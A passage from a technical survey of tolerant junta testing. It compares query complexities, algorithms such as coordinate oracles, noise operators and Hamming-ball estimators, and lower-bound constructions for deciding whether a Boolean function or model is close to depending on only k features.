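Blais and colleagues also give a tester that rejects models far from every k-junta, without the relaxation to 2k. It saves queries by using each pair of inputs to assess many choices of blocks. For each pair, the tester puts every block into a random set R with probability ρ, draws a random input, redraws only the blocks in R, and records whether the output changed. The result helps assess every choice of k kept blocks that avoids R. A given choice avoids R with probability (1 − ρ)^k, so the tester can assess it using that fraction of the pairs.

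The saving comes at the cost of a weaker signal, because each pair redraws only some of the blocks outside the chosen k. To see how much weaker, divide the blocks outside the chosen k into about 1/ρ groups. The disagreements of the groups add up to at least the disagreement of the whole, so an average group has at least a share of about ρ. The full proof gives a lower limit of ρ/3. The resulting tester accepts models within ρε/16 of a k-junta, rejects those more than ε from every k-junta, and uses

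O(k log k / (ε · ρ · (1 − ρ)^k)) queries.

The table shows how the factor 1/(ρ(1 − ρ)^k) depends on ρ.

| ρ | Accepts within | Factor for k = 5 | Factor for k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | ε/320 | 26 | 56 |
| 0.2 | ε/80 | 15 | 430 |
| 0.5 | ε/32 | 64 | 2.1 million |
| 0.9 | ε/18 | 110,000 | 10^20 |

The factor is smallest at ρ = 1/(k + 1), and a lower ρ both reduces tolerance and requires more queries. With ρ near 1/k, the tester needs about k²/ε queries, up to logarithmic factors, but its tolerance is only about ε/(16k). If ρ is constant, the ratio between the two thresholds is also constant, but the number of queries is exponential in k.

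A tolerance that doesn't shrink with k helps when searching for the smallest k that describes a model well. Blais and colleagues run such a search when they test whether two unknown functions are the same up to a relabelling of their features. They raise k until one of the functions passes as nearly a k-junta, then compare the two functions at that k. They point out that if the tolerance fell as k grew, the test would become stricter at each step and the search could run far past the right value.

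Neither of these testers can be relied on to accept the running example with k = 1. No Boolean function is more than 1/2 from the nearest k-junta, so a useful ε is below 1/2. That puts a tolerance of ρε/16 below 1/32 and a tolerance of ε/10 below 1/20, both smaller than the example's distance of 1/16. Estimating the distance with the trade-off tester is also too imprecise for this example. Blais and colleagues derive an estimate that is at least the true distance and at most B times the distance plus ε, for any constant B above 16. Here B times 1/16 is more than 1, so any answer from 1/16 to 1 satisfies the guarantee.

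### Reading a feature without knowing which one it is

De, Mossel and Neeman (2019), in *Junta-Correlation is Testable*, gave the first tester that works for every pair ε1 < ε2 below 1/2 with a number of queries independent of n. They use the exact distance formula, which requires the values of the features in S. To get these values, they build coordinate oracles, which are procedures that each take any input and return the value of one particular relevant feature without revealing which feature it is.

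The implicit-learning testers described earlier also read hidden features, but they rely on each block having only one feature that matters. In a model with exceptions, every feature may matter a little, so De and colleagues first work out which features are worth finding. They split the model into weighted parts, as in the proof behind Blais's exact tester. In the running example, x1 alone has weight 49/64, and each of the 15 combinations of x1 with one or more of features 2 to 5 has weight 1/64.

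A k-junta has no parts that involve more than k features, so only the model's parts with k or fewer features affect how well a k-junta can match it. Suppose that, among these small parts, those involving a given feature have total weight below τ²/k², for some small τ. Then dropping the feature from the best k-junta lowers the correlation by at most τ/k, and dropping all such features lowers it by at most τ. At most k³/τ² features reach the threshold, however large n is, because each small part involves at most k features and the weights sum to at most 1.

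The tester next has to isolate one of these features. This is difficult when a feature affects the output only in combination with others, as in the example, where x2 alone has no correlation with the output. De and colleagues use a random restriction, which fixes each feature at a random value with probability 1 − 1/k and leaves it free otherwise. If the restriction fixes x1, turns on features 3, 4 and 5, and leaves x2 free, the restricted model outputs either x2 or its opposite. In general, with probability on the order of (τ/k)^4, a restriction gives a feature above the threshold its own correlation of at least τ/(4k) with the output.

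To read this feature on an input x, the tester draws two random inputs y and z and a noise string e. It queries the restricted model on y, on z, and on x XOR y XOR z XOR e, and XORs the three answers. Suppose the restricted model copies feature 7. The values of feature 7 in y and z each appear twice and cancel, leaving the value in x XORed with the noise bit. If that bit is 0 slightly more often than 1, the majority result over many repetitions is the value of feature 7 in x. Each of the three queries is a uniformly random setting of the free features, so this works even if the model doesn't copy feature 7 on x.

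Usually the restricted model also depends on other features. With outputs coded as ±1, averaging the product of the three answers cubes the coefficient of each part of the model, which makes weak parts negligible beside strong ones. To suppress the other strong parts, the tester picks a small random group of features, gives their noise bits a slight bias towards 0, and makes all other noise bits fair coin flips. Any part that involves a feature outside the group then averages to zero, and parts that involve several features inside it become very small. If the group contains the wanted feature and no other strong one, the tester can subtract a constant from the average, and the sign of the result gives either the feature's value on every input or the opposite value on every input.

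Most attempts don't produce a coordinate oracle, because the restriction or the group is unsuitable. The tester therefore makes many attempts and keeps only procedures that pass a dictator test, which checks whether a function copies a single feature or its opposite. It then compares the surviving procedures on a batch of random inputs. Two oracles for the same feature almost always agree, or almost always disagree if one gives the opposite value, whereas oracles for different features agree about half the time. After the tester removes duplicates, the number of candidate features is polynomial in k and 1/τ. Reading one candidate's value on one input takes a number of queries polynomial in k, apart from a term that depends on the allowed chance of error.

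The number of attempts the tester makes grows like (k/τ)^12, where τ is one-eighth of the gap between ε1 and ε2. For k = 5 and a gap of 0.1, that is about 10^31 attempts, ignoring constant factors. The result shows that the number of queries need not depend on n, but an auditor could not run the procedure as written.

### From candidate features to a verdict

The tester draws random inputs, queries the model on each, and reads the value of every candidate feature. For each choice of k candidates, it sorts the inputs into 2^k cells, one for each setting of the chosen features. It averages the outputs in each cell, then averages the absolute values of these averages over the cells. Using the distance formula, it converts the result into an estimate of the model's distance to the best rule on those features. It keeps the choice with the smallest estimate.

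The tester reuses the same inputs for every choice of candidates, but it needs enough of them for all the estimates to be accurate at once. With c candidates there are fewer than 2^c choices, so this adds only a term proportional to c to the number of inputs needed in each cell. The total is 2^k · poly(k, 1/(ε2 − ε1)) queries, where the factor 2^k comes from filling all the cells and poly is a polynomial in k and the inverse of the gap.

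The tester accepts if the estimated distance is at most the midpoint of ε1 and ε2. The running example with k = 1 has two cells, with average outputs of about +7/8 and −7/8, so the estimated distance is close to 1/16. With ε1 = 0.07 and ε2 = 0.1, the midpoint is 0.085, so the tester accepts. De and colleagues give 0.05 and 0.1 as a similar pair that no setting of the trade-off tester can separate.

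The procedure also outputs the rule it found, as a table with 2^k entries over k unnamed features. An auditor might learn that some feature predicts the model's decision 94% of the time, but not whether that feature is income or postcode. De and colleagues add that the search can be limited to any chosen type of junta, so an auditor could test whether the model is close to a small decision tree instead of an arbitrary table.

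They also note that the factor 2^k is essentially unavoidable for a procedure that outputs the rule, since a table on k features takes 2^k bits. A tester only has to accept or reject, so this argument does not apply to it, and later testers need far fewer queries when k is large.

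## How far can the number of queries be reduced?

De and colleagues' tester has to fill 2^k cells with random inputs, or about a million cells when k = 20. Three later testers avoid filling the cells. For a fixed gap between ε1 and ε2, two need 2^Õ(√k) queries and the third needs 2^Õ(k^(1/3)), where Õ hides constant factors and powers of logarithms. Like De and colleagues' tester, all three start from a set of candidate features, which they read through coordinate oracles.

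### Fourier weight and noise

If every bit is coded as +1 or −1, the XOR of several features is their product, and any model is a weighted sum of XORs, one for each set S of features. The coefficient of S is the share of inputs on which the model agrees with that XOR, minus the share on which it disagrees. Its square is the Fourier weight of S. These are the "parts" and "weights" of the earlier proofs. The running example agrees with x1 on 15/16 of inputs and disagrees on 1/16, so the coefficient of {x1} is 7/8 and its weight is 49/64. A tester can estimate many coefficients from one batch of random queries, because it can compare the same outputs with any XOR.

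Suppose an auditor fixes the features in a set U and averages the output over the others. Any XOR that includes an averaged feature is +1 and −1 equally often, so it averages to zero and only the parts inside U remain. The correlation between the model and the best rule on U is the average absolute value of the sum of these parts, so the distance formula depends only on them. A set of k features contains 2^k parts, so a tester that estimates each one separately saves no queries.

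Noise shrinks parts with many features more than parts with few. To apply noise at an input x, the tester keeps each feature of x with probability ρ, redraws it otherwise, and averages the model's output over many such copies. An XOR of m features averages to zero if the tester redraws any of them, so noise multiplies each part with m features by ρ^m. With ρ = 0.9, a part with one feature keeps 90% of its size and a part with five keeps 59%. The model's overall average does not change.

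### Drawing many features at a time

*Junta Distance Approximation with Sub-Exponential Queries* (Iyer, Tal and Whitmeyer, 2021) gave the first tester of this kind whose number of queries grows more slowly than exponentially in k. Let U be the unknown set of k features that gives the best rule. The tester treats the small and large parts of U differently.

If nearly all the weight inside U is on parts with at most about √k features, the tester can estimate the coefficient of every set that small. A preliminary step first reduces the candidate features to a number proportional to k, so there are only about k^√k = 2^(√k · log k) such sets. The estimates must be very accurate because their errors add up, but 2^Õ(√k) queries are enough. The tester can then calculate the correlation for every choice of k candidates without further queries.

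If much of the weight is on larger parts, each of these parts reveals many features of U at once. The tester would like to draw parts with probability equal to their weight, but no efficient classical method can do this for an arbitrary model. Iyer and colleagues instead draw sets of about √k features according to their normalised influence, which for a set V is

the sum, over all parts S that contain V, of weight(S) / (number of subsets of S as large as V).

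Drawing V this way has the same result as drawing a part by weight from those with at least √k features and then picking √k of its features at random.

To estimate normalised influence, the tester fixes some features at random values and leaves the others free. If the free features of a part S are exactly those in V, the part becomes an XOR of V, possibly with its sign reversed, and contributes to the coefficient of V. The tester repeats this with fewer and fewer free features, so a large part shrinks and has a good chance of reaching size √k at some stage. The sum of V's squared coefficients over all stages gives V's normalised influence to within a constant factor, apart from the contribution of parts with more than k features.

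A drawn set has a constant probability of lying entirely inside U, but the tester cannot detect when it does. The tester therefore draws several sets and explores every possibility in a search tree. On each branch, it fixes the features found so far and draws again. About √k successful draws would find all k features of U, so the tree needs a depth proportional to √k and has 2^Õ(√k) branches. At least one branch probably finds only features in U, and fixing them leaves little weight on large parts inside U. The tester then estimates the small coefficients on each branch and checks every set of k candidates that contains the features found there.

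Ignoring the large parts can make a wrong set look better than U, the correct set. Iyer and colleagues give the example 1 − x − y + xy, whose average absolute value is 1. Without the xy term, the average rises to 1.5. They avoid this problem by adding noise before leaving out the large parts. The noise makes those parts negligible for every candidate set, and it cannot raise the average absolute value. The correct set loses little, because on the right branch most of its weight is already on small parts.

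The tester needs 2^Õ(√(k/ε)) queries to estimate the distance to within ε. It is highly adaptive because each level of the tree depends on the features found at earlier levels.

### Estimating an average from nearby inputs

Nadimpalli and Patel reached the same dependence on k with a non-adaptive tester. Their method estimates the average in the distance formula using inputs from a Hamming ball, the set of all inputs that differ from a chosen input x in at most r features. The radius r must be large enough for the ball to contain information about the average, but the number of queries grows quickly with r.

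The majority function shows that the radius r must grow at least as fast as √n. With n = 10,000 features, majority gives each answer about half the time, and the number of features that are on in a random input typically differs from 5,000 by about 50. A ball of radius 5 around the input contains inputs with both answers only if its center is within about 5 votes of a tie, which happens 8% of the time. In the other 92% of cases, every output in the ball is the same, so the tester cannot distinguish majority from a constant function.

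A radius of order √n is also enough, up to logarithmic factors. The argument starts from f(x), which is the model's average plus the contributions of all the other parts. Flipping feature j changes the sign of only the parts that contain j, so half the difference between f(x) and the new output is the sum of those parts. Adding these half-differences over all features counts each part once for every feature in it. Flipping pairs, triples and larger groups gives similar sums, in which each part counts once for every group of that size it contains.

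The tester can combine these sums to multiply every part with m features by p(m), where p is any polynomial with p(0) = 0 and degree at most r. Subtracting the result from f(x) leaves the average unchanged and multiplies each other part by 1 − p(m). If p is flat, meaning that p(m) is close to 1 for every m from 1 to n, little besides the average remains. Making p exactly 1 at all n points requires degree n, but earlier work on approximate inclusion-exclusion by Linial and Nisan, and by Kahn, Linial and Samorodnitsky, shows that a degree of about √n gives a good approximation.

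In the running example, fixing x1 leaves four relevant features. The polynomial p(m) = m − m²/5 equals 0.8, 1.2, 1.2 and 0.8 at m = 1, 2, 3 and 4, so a ball of radius 2 is enough to reduce every unwanted part to a fifth of its size. The true average has absolute value 0.875. The estimate is 0.8 around some inputs and 1 around others, and its mean over all inputs is exactly 0.875, which gives the correct distance of 1/16 for {x1}.

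### Using the same ball for every set of features

The inputs in a ball around x that agree with x on a set U form a smaller ball over the remaining features, so the tester can use one ball to assess every U. With only the five relevant features of the example, a ball of radius 2 contains 16 inputs. The 11 that leave x1 unchanged give an estimate for {x1}, and the 11 that leave x2 unchanged give one for {x2}. Averaged over all centres, the estimated distance is 0.0625 for {x1} and about 0.41 for {x2}, whose true distance is 0.5. The second estimate is too low because the unwanted parts have not fully disappeared, and taking absolute values stops their positive and negative contributions from cancelling. A larger radius reduces this error.

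When n = 2k, fixing k features leaves k others, so a radius of about √k is enough. There are fewer than 4^k possible sets U, and the estimates for all of them must be accurate at once. The number of random samples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of sets, so this requires a number of balls proportional to k/ε². The total is 2^Õ(√k) queries for a fixed ε. The tester is non-adaptive because it draws all the centres in advance.

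The required radius grows with the number of features. Nadimpalli and Patel suggest thinking of the coordinate oracles as leaving k^10 candidates, which would require a radius of about k^5. They use noise to bring the radius back to about √k. For each set U, they keep the features in U fixed and add noise to the others, which leaves the average unchanged but suppresses parts that involve many features outside U. Because the noise suppresses these larger parts, the polynomial needs to be flat only up to about k features.

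More noise would allow a smaller radius, but the same queries must work for every possible U. The tester therefore adds noise to all features and, for each U, uses the copies in which the features in U have not changed. The chance that none of the k features in U is redrawn is ρ^k. For k = 20, this is about one in a million with ρ = 1/2 and about one in 160 with ρ = 1 − 1/√k. Nadimpalli and Patel choose ρ close to the second value, which keeps the loss to 2^Õ(√k).

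Even a small ball contains too many inputs to query, about n^√k, if it must cover all n original features. The tester can instead obtain the sums it needs by measuring how the average output changes as it adds a little noise. Noise multiplies a part with m features by ρ^m, where ρ = 1 means no noise. The successive derivatives of ρ^m at ρ = 1 are m, m(m − 1) and so on. Up to constant factors, these are the numbers of single features, pairs and larger groups in the part. The tester estimates the average output at several values of ρ just below 1 and calculates the derivatives numerically.

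The simplest numerical formula would require errors as small as 2^-k, and so exponentially many queries. Nadimpalli and Patel use a formula with more values of ρ, whose error falls faster as the values move closer together. The complete tester needs 2^Õ(√(k · log(1/ε))) queries, up to factors polynomial in k and 1/ε. This also improves on the earlier adaptive tester when ε is small.

### The connection with learning conjunctions

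Chen, Patel and Servedio (2025), in *A Mysterious Connection Between Tolerant Junta Testing and Agnostically Learning Conjunctions*, reduced the number of queries further by connecting the problem to a machine learning problem, agnostically learning conjunctions. A conjunction is a rule that outputs yes only when every condition on a list holds, such as "employed, and no missed payments, and at the same address for two years". An agnostic learner receives labelled samples from an unknown distribution and must predict the labels nearly as well as the best conjunction does, even if no conjunction fits the data perfectly.

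The connection uses the spectral sample, a distribution that selects each set of features with probability equal to its Fourier weight. For the running example, it selects {x1} about 77% of the time and otherwise a larger set that contains x1. Each selected set can be written as a string that marks the features it contains. The set lies inside U exactly when every feature outside U is unmarked, and this condition is a conjunction. Searching for the k features that contain the most weight therefore means searching for a conjunction that leaves out at most k features and accepts as many of these strings as possible. An agnostic learner searches for a conjunction that accepts many positive examples and few negative ones.

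Chen and colleagues' learner runs in time 2^Õ(n^(1/3)) for a fixed excess error, compared with 2^Õ(√n) for the fastest algorithm published earlier. It works as follows:

1. Draw n^(1/3) examples labelled yes, and hope that all of them satisfy the best conjunction. Any feature that appears in its conditions must then have the same value in every example.
2. Keep only the inputs that differ from the first example in at most n^(2/3) of the features on which the examples agree. Each of these inputs violates at most n^(2/3) conditions of the best conjunction.
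3. Fit a polynomial to the labels of these inputs. A degree of about n^(1/3), the square root of n^(2/3), is enough to approximate the conjunction here.
4. Answer no on all other inputs. Repeat the whole procedure many times and keep the hypothesis with the fewest errors on fresh samples.

Few examples are enough in step 1 because each useful one rules out many features. If more than a fraction ε of the positive examples that satisfy the best conjunction would fall outside the region kept in step 2, the next positive example that satisfies this conjunction has probability at least ε of removing more than n^(2/3) features from those on which the examples agree. This can happen at most n^(1/3) times. A run therefore succeeds with probability at least about ε^(n^(1/3)), up to a constant in the exponent, and the number of repetitions is at most 2^Õ(n^(1/3)).

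The same balance explains how many queries the junta testers need. Suppose the search for features can stop when the remaining parts inside U have at most ℓ features. It then needs about k/ℓ successful draws, which take about 2^(k/ℓ) queries by repeated guessing. Iyer and colleagues estimate every remaining coefficient, which takes about 2^ℓ queries, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The two exponents are equal when ℓ = √k. Chen and colleagues use a local estimator, which needs a ball of radius only about √ℓ for parts with at most ℓ features. This lowers the second exponent to about √ℓ, so they can stop the search earlier, at ℓ = k^(2/3), where both exponents are k^(1/3).

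Ordinary noise is too gradual to remove the parts with more than ℓ features. To use the local estimator, the tester has to make their weight extremely small without changing the smaller parts much. Chen and colleagues combine several levels of noise so that a part with m features is multiplied by

(1 − (1 − ρ^m)^κ)^Δ, where ρ = 1 − 1/(2ℓ).

The whole numbers κ and Δ control how sharply the multiplier falls as the number of features grows. With ℓ = 100, κ = 10 and Δ = 20, the operator multiplies a part with 100 features by 0.998 and a part with 1,000 features by about 10^-24. Ordinary noise that multiplied the first part by 0.998 would multiply the second by 0.98. The operator counts only features that the search has not yet found, so it preserves parts that consist mostly of features already found.

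### Filtering features without a quantum computer

A quantum computer can draw from the spectral sample with one query per draw. Chen and colleagues first describe a tester that uses this ability. It draws k^(1/3) sets, assumes they all lie inside U, and treats their features as found. A classical tester cannot imitate this directly, because even approximate draws from the spectral sample would require a number of queries exponential in k.

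Their classical tester instead starts with all the candidate features and repeatedly filters out irrelevant ones (those outside U). In each round, it picks a small group of candidates at random and averages the model's output over their values, which removes every part of the output that involves any of them. If the whole group is irrelevant, the parts that involve only features in U are unaffected, while parts that involve many irrelevant features almost always disappear.

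For instance, suppose there are 2,000 candidates, 1,000 of them irrelevant, and the tester guesses a group of 50 that all happen to be irrelevant. A part with 100 irrelevant features then has about a 0.45% chance of surviving, compared with 77% for a part with five. Large parts that survive therefore consist mostly of relevant features. The tester draws sets from these parts by normalised influence and adds the features in those sets to a new, smaller list of candidates. It continues until few large parts have many features outside the new list.

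The tester cannot check whether a guess was right, so it makes many guesses and keeps the list from each one. In the example, the chance that all 50 guessed features are irrelevant is less than one in 10^15. With groups of size k^(1/3), up to logarithmic factors, the tester makes 2^Õ(k^(1/3)) guesses. At least one list is likely to contain at most half as many irrelevant features as before and still cover the large parts inside U. Repeating the filtering about log k times produces a list with no irrelevant features. The tester then uses the sharper noise and the local estimator to complete the test.

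The filtering needs more accurate estimates of normalised influence than Iyer and colleagues had, so Chen and colleagues give a method that estimates it to any desired accuracy. The complete tester uses 2^Õ(k^(1/3)) queries for a fixed gap. Non-adaptive testers need at least 2^Ω̃(√k) queries, where Ω̃ is the lower-bound counterpart of Õ, so they cannot match the complete tester for large k.

### Query counts and running time

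These bounds count calls to the model, but the auditor's computer also has to compare sets of features. Iyer and colleagues' tester takes time exponential in k/ε. Nadimpalli and Patel's takes time exponential in k, and they ask whether a running time polynomial in the number of queries is possible. With k = 20 and n = 40, there are about 138 billion possible sets of k features, and checking them all at a million sets per second takes 38 hours. With k = 50 and n = 100, there are about 10^29, which would take 3 × 10^15 years at the same speed, regardless of the number of queries.

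The asymptotic bounds also do not show which tester needs the fewest queries at k = 20. The table shows the two smaller exponents multiplied by log k or by (log k)^2, using base-2 logarithms. For comparison, 2^20 is about one million.

| Factor in the exponent | 2^(√k · factor) | 2^(k^(1/3) · factor) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | 7 |
| log k | 660,000 | 3,400 |
| (log k)² | 10^25 | 2 × 10^15 |

Any of these rows is consistent with the Õ notation. If the exponent in the query count had two logarithmic factors for the k^(1/3) tester and one for a √k tester, the √k tester would use fewer queries until k reached about 600 million.

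For k = 20 and an allowed error of ε = 0.05, the simplest version of Nadimpalli and Patel's tester, which is for n = 2k, needs far more queries than sorting random inputs into cells. Fixing 20 features leaves 20 others, and a Chebyshev polynomial of degree 7, a standard way to build a flat polynomial, reduces each unwanted part to about a twelfth of its size. A ball of radius 7 over 40 features contains 23 million inputs. Using k/ε² = 8,000 balls, with the constant factor taken as 1, requires 1.9 × 10^11 queries, or about a sixth of all possible inputs. Sorting random inputs into 2^20 cells, with an average of 400 in each, gives similar accuracy with only about 420 million queries.

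The general versions are much further from practical use. Nadimpalli and Patel set the spacing between noise levels to about (rk)^-1000, where r is the radius. With k = 20 and r = 5, this is 10^-2000, and reaching the accuracy their algorithm then needs would take more than 10^2,000,000 queries. Iyer and colleagues' bound on the number of branches in their search exceeds 10^180 for k = 20 and ε = 0.1. These figures come from constants chosen for the proofs, and a careful implementation could probably use far smaller constants.

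Chen and colleagues' sharper noise also has no guaranteed effect at this size. In their quantum tester, κ is 10 · log(k'/ε), where k' is the number of candidate features. With k = 20, k' = 40, ε = 0.1 and natural logarithms, κ is about 60 and ℓ is about 7. The guarantee covers only parts with at least κℓ features, about 440, but the model has only 40. If k' stays at 2k, this threshold exceeds the number of candidates until k reaches about half a million.

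## Why is tolerant testing hard, and which relaxations make it cheap?

Some of the queries that tolerant testing needs are unavoidable. To prove that q queries are too few, theorists build two random families of functions, one whose functions are within ε1 of a k-junta and one whose functions are more than ε2 from every k-junta. They then show that the answers to any q queries look almost the same for both families. Yao's principle extends such a proof to randomised testers, because a randomised tester is a random choice among deterministic ones and so cannot do better on average than the best of them.

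Chockler and Gutfreund's bound for exact testing has this form, but its near-sparse functions must be perfect juntas. In tolerant testing, these functions can differ from a junta on some inputs, and a theorist can choose those inputs to make the two families harder to tell apart.

### Hiding the difference from a fixed batch of queries

The first bounds were for non-adaptive testers. In 2019, Levi and Waingarten proved that for some constant thresholds these testers need about k² queries, while exact non-adaptive testing takes only about k^(3/2). Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten then raised the lower bound to 2^(k^η) queries for any η below 1/2, but only for thresholds that shrink as k grows, with ε2 around 1/√k. Iyer and colleagues noted that this did not rule out a tester whose query count is polynomial in k and exponential only in the inverse of the gap.

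Chen, De and colleagues (2023) ruled out that possibility in *Mildly Exponential Lower Bounds on Tolerant Testers for Monotonicity, Unateness, and Juntas*. They proved that any non-adaptive tester with ε1 = 0.1 and ε2 = 0.2 needs 2^Ω(√k) queries, where Ω(...) means "at least a constant multiple of". Both this proof and the previous one divide the features into control features and action features, and hide the division from the tester. The control features work like the addressing features in the bound for exact non-adaptive testing, and select a small function of the action features.

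A simple version with k = 1 million shows how this works. Let the model have a million control features and a million action features, and draw a secret random bit for each setting of the control features. The output depends on how many action features are on:

- If the number is within 125 of half a million, the output is 0. This happens on about 20% of inputs.
- If the number is higher, the output is the secret bit.
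- If the number is lower, the output is the secret bit in the near-sparse family and its opposite in the other family.

In the near-sparse family, the control features alone predict about 90% of the outputs. In the other family, the outputs above and below the middle band cancel, and no rule that uses a million features predicts much more than 60%.

To tell the families apart, a tester needs two inputs with the same control setting, one above the band and one below it. Such inputs differ in at least 252 features, all of them action features. Because the division is random, the differing features of a given pair are all action features with probability at most 2^-252, so even 10^37 queries would probably include no such pair. The exponent is proportional to √k because the number of action features that are on typically varies by about √k. The bound is therefore much weaker for smaller k. With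 k = 10,000, the same calculation shows only that about a thousand queries are too few.

In Pallavoor and co-authors' version, the action features matter only when exactly half the control features are on. With 10,000 control features, this happens on 0.8% of inputs, so the two families can differ only slightly in their distance from the juntas. Chen and colleagues removed this limit by letting every control setting select a function.

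Nadimpalli and Patel extended the bound to smaller gaps, proving that non-adaptive testers need 2^Ω̃(√(k · log(1/ε))) queries for a gap of ε. This matches their tester up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The bound holds if ε is not much smaller than 2^-k. For smaller ε, De and colleagues' tester uses a number of queries polynomial in 1/ε.

An adaptive tester can defeat the control-and-action construction. It starts from a random input and changes one feature at a time. Changing a control feature selects a new secret bit and changes the output about 40% of the time, while changing an action feature almost never changes the output. Forty random starting points, or about 80 million queries, are enough to tell the two kinds of feature apart. The tester can then hold the control features fixed and compare inputs on either side of the band.

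### Hiding it from an adaptive tester

Chen and Patel (2023), in *New Lower Bounds for Adaptive Tolerant Junta Testing*, found two families of functions for which earlier answers don't help choose the next query. In the smallest useful case, the model has k + 2 features. A function in the far-from-sparse family assigns each input an output by an independent fair coin flip. A function in the near-sparse family has two secret features, and each setting of the other k features leaves a group of four inputs. Their outputs, coded as +1 and −1, are random except that their product must be −1, so three agree and one differs.

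The best rule on the k non-secret features therefore errs on exactly 1/4 of the inputs, which is the distance. Four independent coin flips split two against two with probability 3/8, three against one with probability 1/2, and otherwise all agree, so the best rule then errs on 5/16 of the inputs on average. When k is large, every choice of k features gives almost exactly this error rate, and the distance is about 0.31.

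In the near-sparse family, any three outputs in a group are still independent fair coin flips. The tester gets no evidence about the product until it queries all four inputs in a group, which include a pair that differs in exactly the two secret features. Making q queries gives fewer than q²/2 pairs of inputs, and each pair can match only one of the (k + 2)(k + 1)/2 possible choices of secret features. The tester therefore needs a number of queries proportional to k.

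With ℓ secret features, each group has 2^ℓ inputs, and Chen and Patel again fix the product of the outputs. The tester now needs a number of queries at least proportional to the square root of the number of ways to choose the secret features. For fixed ℓ, this is about k^(ℓ/2). But one constraint on a larger group has less effect on the distance. The table shows the trade-off for k = 100.

| Secret features | Distance, near-sparse family | Distance, other family | Gap | Square root of number of choices |
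|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.313 | 0.063 | 72 |
| 3 | 0.344 | 0.363 | 0.020 | 421 |
| 4 | 0.395 | 0.402 | 0.0065 | 2,144 |
| 5 | 0.428 | 0.430 | 0.0023 | 9,827 |

Each extra secret feature divides the gap by about 3, so the number of secret features, ℓ, can grow in proportion to log(1/gap). This gives Chen and Patel's lower bound of k^Ω(log(1/gap)) queries.

The distances in the table rise towards 1/2. To cover other thresholds between 0.01 and 0.49, Chen and Patel use the hard function only when a few particular features are all off. On all other inputs, they draw each output with a fixed bias towards 0. They can set both distances as needed by choosing the number of these features and the bias.

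When the gap is 1/k, the bound is k^Ω(log k), which grows faster than any polynomial, while an exact tester with ε = 1/k needs only about k² queries. According to Chen and Patel, the bound was the first proof that tolerance makes adaptive testing superpolynomially harder for a natural property of Boolean functions. The bound also rules out any tester whose query count is a fixed polynomial in k times a factor that depends only on the thresholds.

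### The case of a wide gap

For a constant gap, Chen and Patel's lower bound is only a fixed power of k. Tal and Yuan point out how much this leaves open. Suppose ε1 = 0.01 and ε2 = 0.49. The tester then only has to separate models that some k-feature rule predicts at least 99% of the time from models that no such rule predicts more than 51% of the time. As of June 2026, nobody had proved a superpolynomial lower bound for this task or found a tester that uses exp(o(k^(1/3))) queries, where the exponent grows more slowly than k^(1/3). The number of queries needed could be polynomial in k or close to what the best known tester uses.

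Chen and Patel explain why their method is unlikely to settle the question. With n^r queries, a tester can query every input within r changes of a random one. It can then look for k features such that one output is clearly more common than the other among the queried inputs that match the random one on those features. Completely random functions rarely show such a bias, but functions that are closer to a k-junta show it often enough to detect. With r proportional to log(1/gap), this test separates the two families in about as many queries as the lower bound requires, at least when n is polynomial in k. A much stronger bound would therefore need far-from-sparse functions that are not completely random.

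They also considered letting the outputs within a group depend on one another through more than a single product. This would allow a larger gap in distance, but the tester could then find evidence in smaller sets of queries, and the bound would be no better. They suggest looking for functions that match only on small Hamming balls, as in the non-adaptive proofs. Such a proof would also have to show that an adaptive tester can't find the control features.

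### Allowing the rule more features

A tester needs far fewer queries if it must still accept models within ε1 of a k-junta but has to reject only those far from every k'-junta, for some k' larger than k. It may then accept or reject a model that is close to a k'-junta but not to a k-junta.

This relaxation reduces the number of queries very little in exact testing. Fischer and his co-authors asked in 2004 whether a tester could separate k-juntas from functions far from every 2k-junta with substantially fewer than k queries. Ron and Tsur later proved that this still takes about k queries, up to logarithmic factors. In tolerant testing, the relaxation can reduce the number of queries exponentially. The 2016 version of Blais and colleagues' penalty-based tester already takes a polynomial number of queries with k' = 4k, but only if ε2 is at least 16 times ε1.

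De and colleagues removed the restriction on the thresholds, but their k' is much larger, proportional to k²/ε², where ε is the gap. Iyer and colleagues reduced k' to O(k/ε²), still with a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/ε.

The relaxed tester does less work because it doesn't have to find the best k features. Iyer and colleagues use coordinate oracles to narrow the features to k' candidates that include nearly everything a good k-junta could use. A strict tester would then have to search these candidates for the best k, but the relaxed tester keeps them all. It only has to estimate the model's distance from the best rule on that one set, which requires neither a search over sets nor a table with a cell for every setting of its features.

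The estimate is at most ε above the distance to the nearest k-junta, because the candidates can do nearly as well as any k features. It is at most ε below the distance to the nearest k'-junta, because the rule uses at most k' features. The test sets the allowed error ε to a third of the gap between the thresholds and compares the estimate with their midpoint.

For k = 10 and ε = 0.1, k/ε² is 1,000, and k' is 1,000 times a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The corresponding figure for De and colleagues' tester is 10,000, also before a constant. If the constant in the newer result were 1, every model with at most 1,000 features would be a k'-junta, and the tester could accept all of them without breaking its guarantee. For a larger model, a rejection would still be evidence that no rule on ten features comes within ε1 of it, but an acceptance would show only that some rule on 1,000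 features comes within ε2, which is much weaker than the ten-feature explanation the auditor wanted.

Chen and Patel proved that no tester can succeed with a number of queries polynomial in k and 1/gap if k' = k + o(k), meaning that the extra features become a vanishing fraction of k as k grows. If k' = (1 + γ)k for small enough γ, they proved that a tester needs (1/γ)^Ω(log(1/gap)) queries.

Their proof first changes the near-sparse family so that allowing a few extra features doesn't help. Within each group, inputs that differ in only a few secret features still have independent outputs, but those that differ in more may share one random bit. With fewer independent bits, a group's outputs split less evenly, so the function is closer to a k-junta. The gap then remains even if the rule for a function in the other family may use somewhat more than k features.

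Chen and Patel replace each feature with the XOR of several new ones to turn a few extra features into a fixed proportion of k. Suppose each XOR uses ten features. A rule that uses only nine of them does no better than one that uses none, because the missing feature leaves the XOR completely undetermined. So if testing with k = 20 and k' = 22 requires Q queries, testing with k = 200 and k' = 229 requires at least Q.

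This leaves a large range between k + o(k) and O(k/ε²). Chen and Patel ask whether k' = 2k allows a polynomial number of queries at every gap. That guarantee would be much more useful to an auditor, since an acceptance with k = 10 would then suggest that the model depends on at most 20 features.

### Quantum queries

Changing how the tester queries the model can also reduce the number of queries. In *Efficient Non-Adaptive Quantum Algorithms for Tolerant Junta Testing*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave a non-adaptive quantum tester that makes O(k log k) queries for constant thresholds that satisfy 4ε1 < ε2. Each query draws one set of features from the spectral sample.

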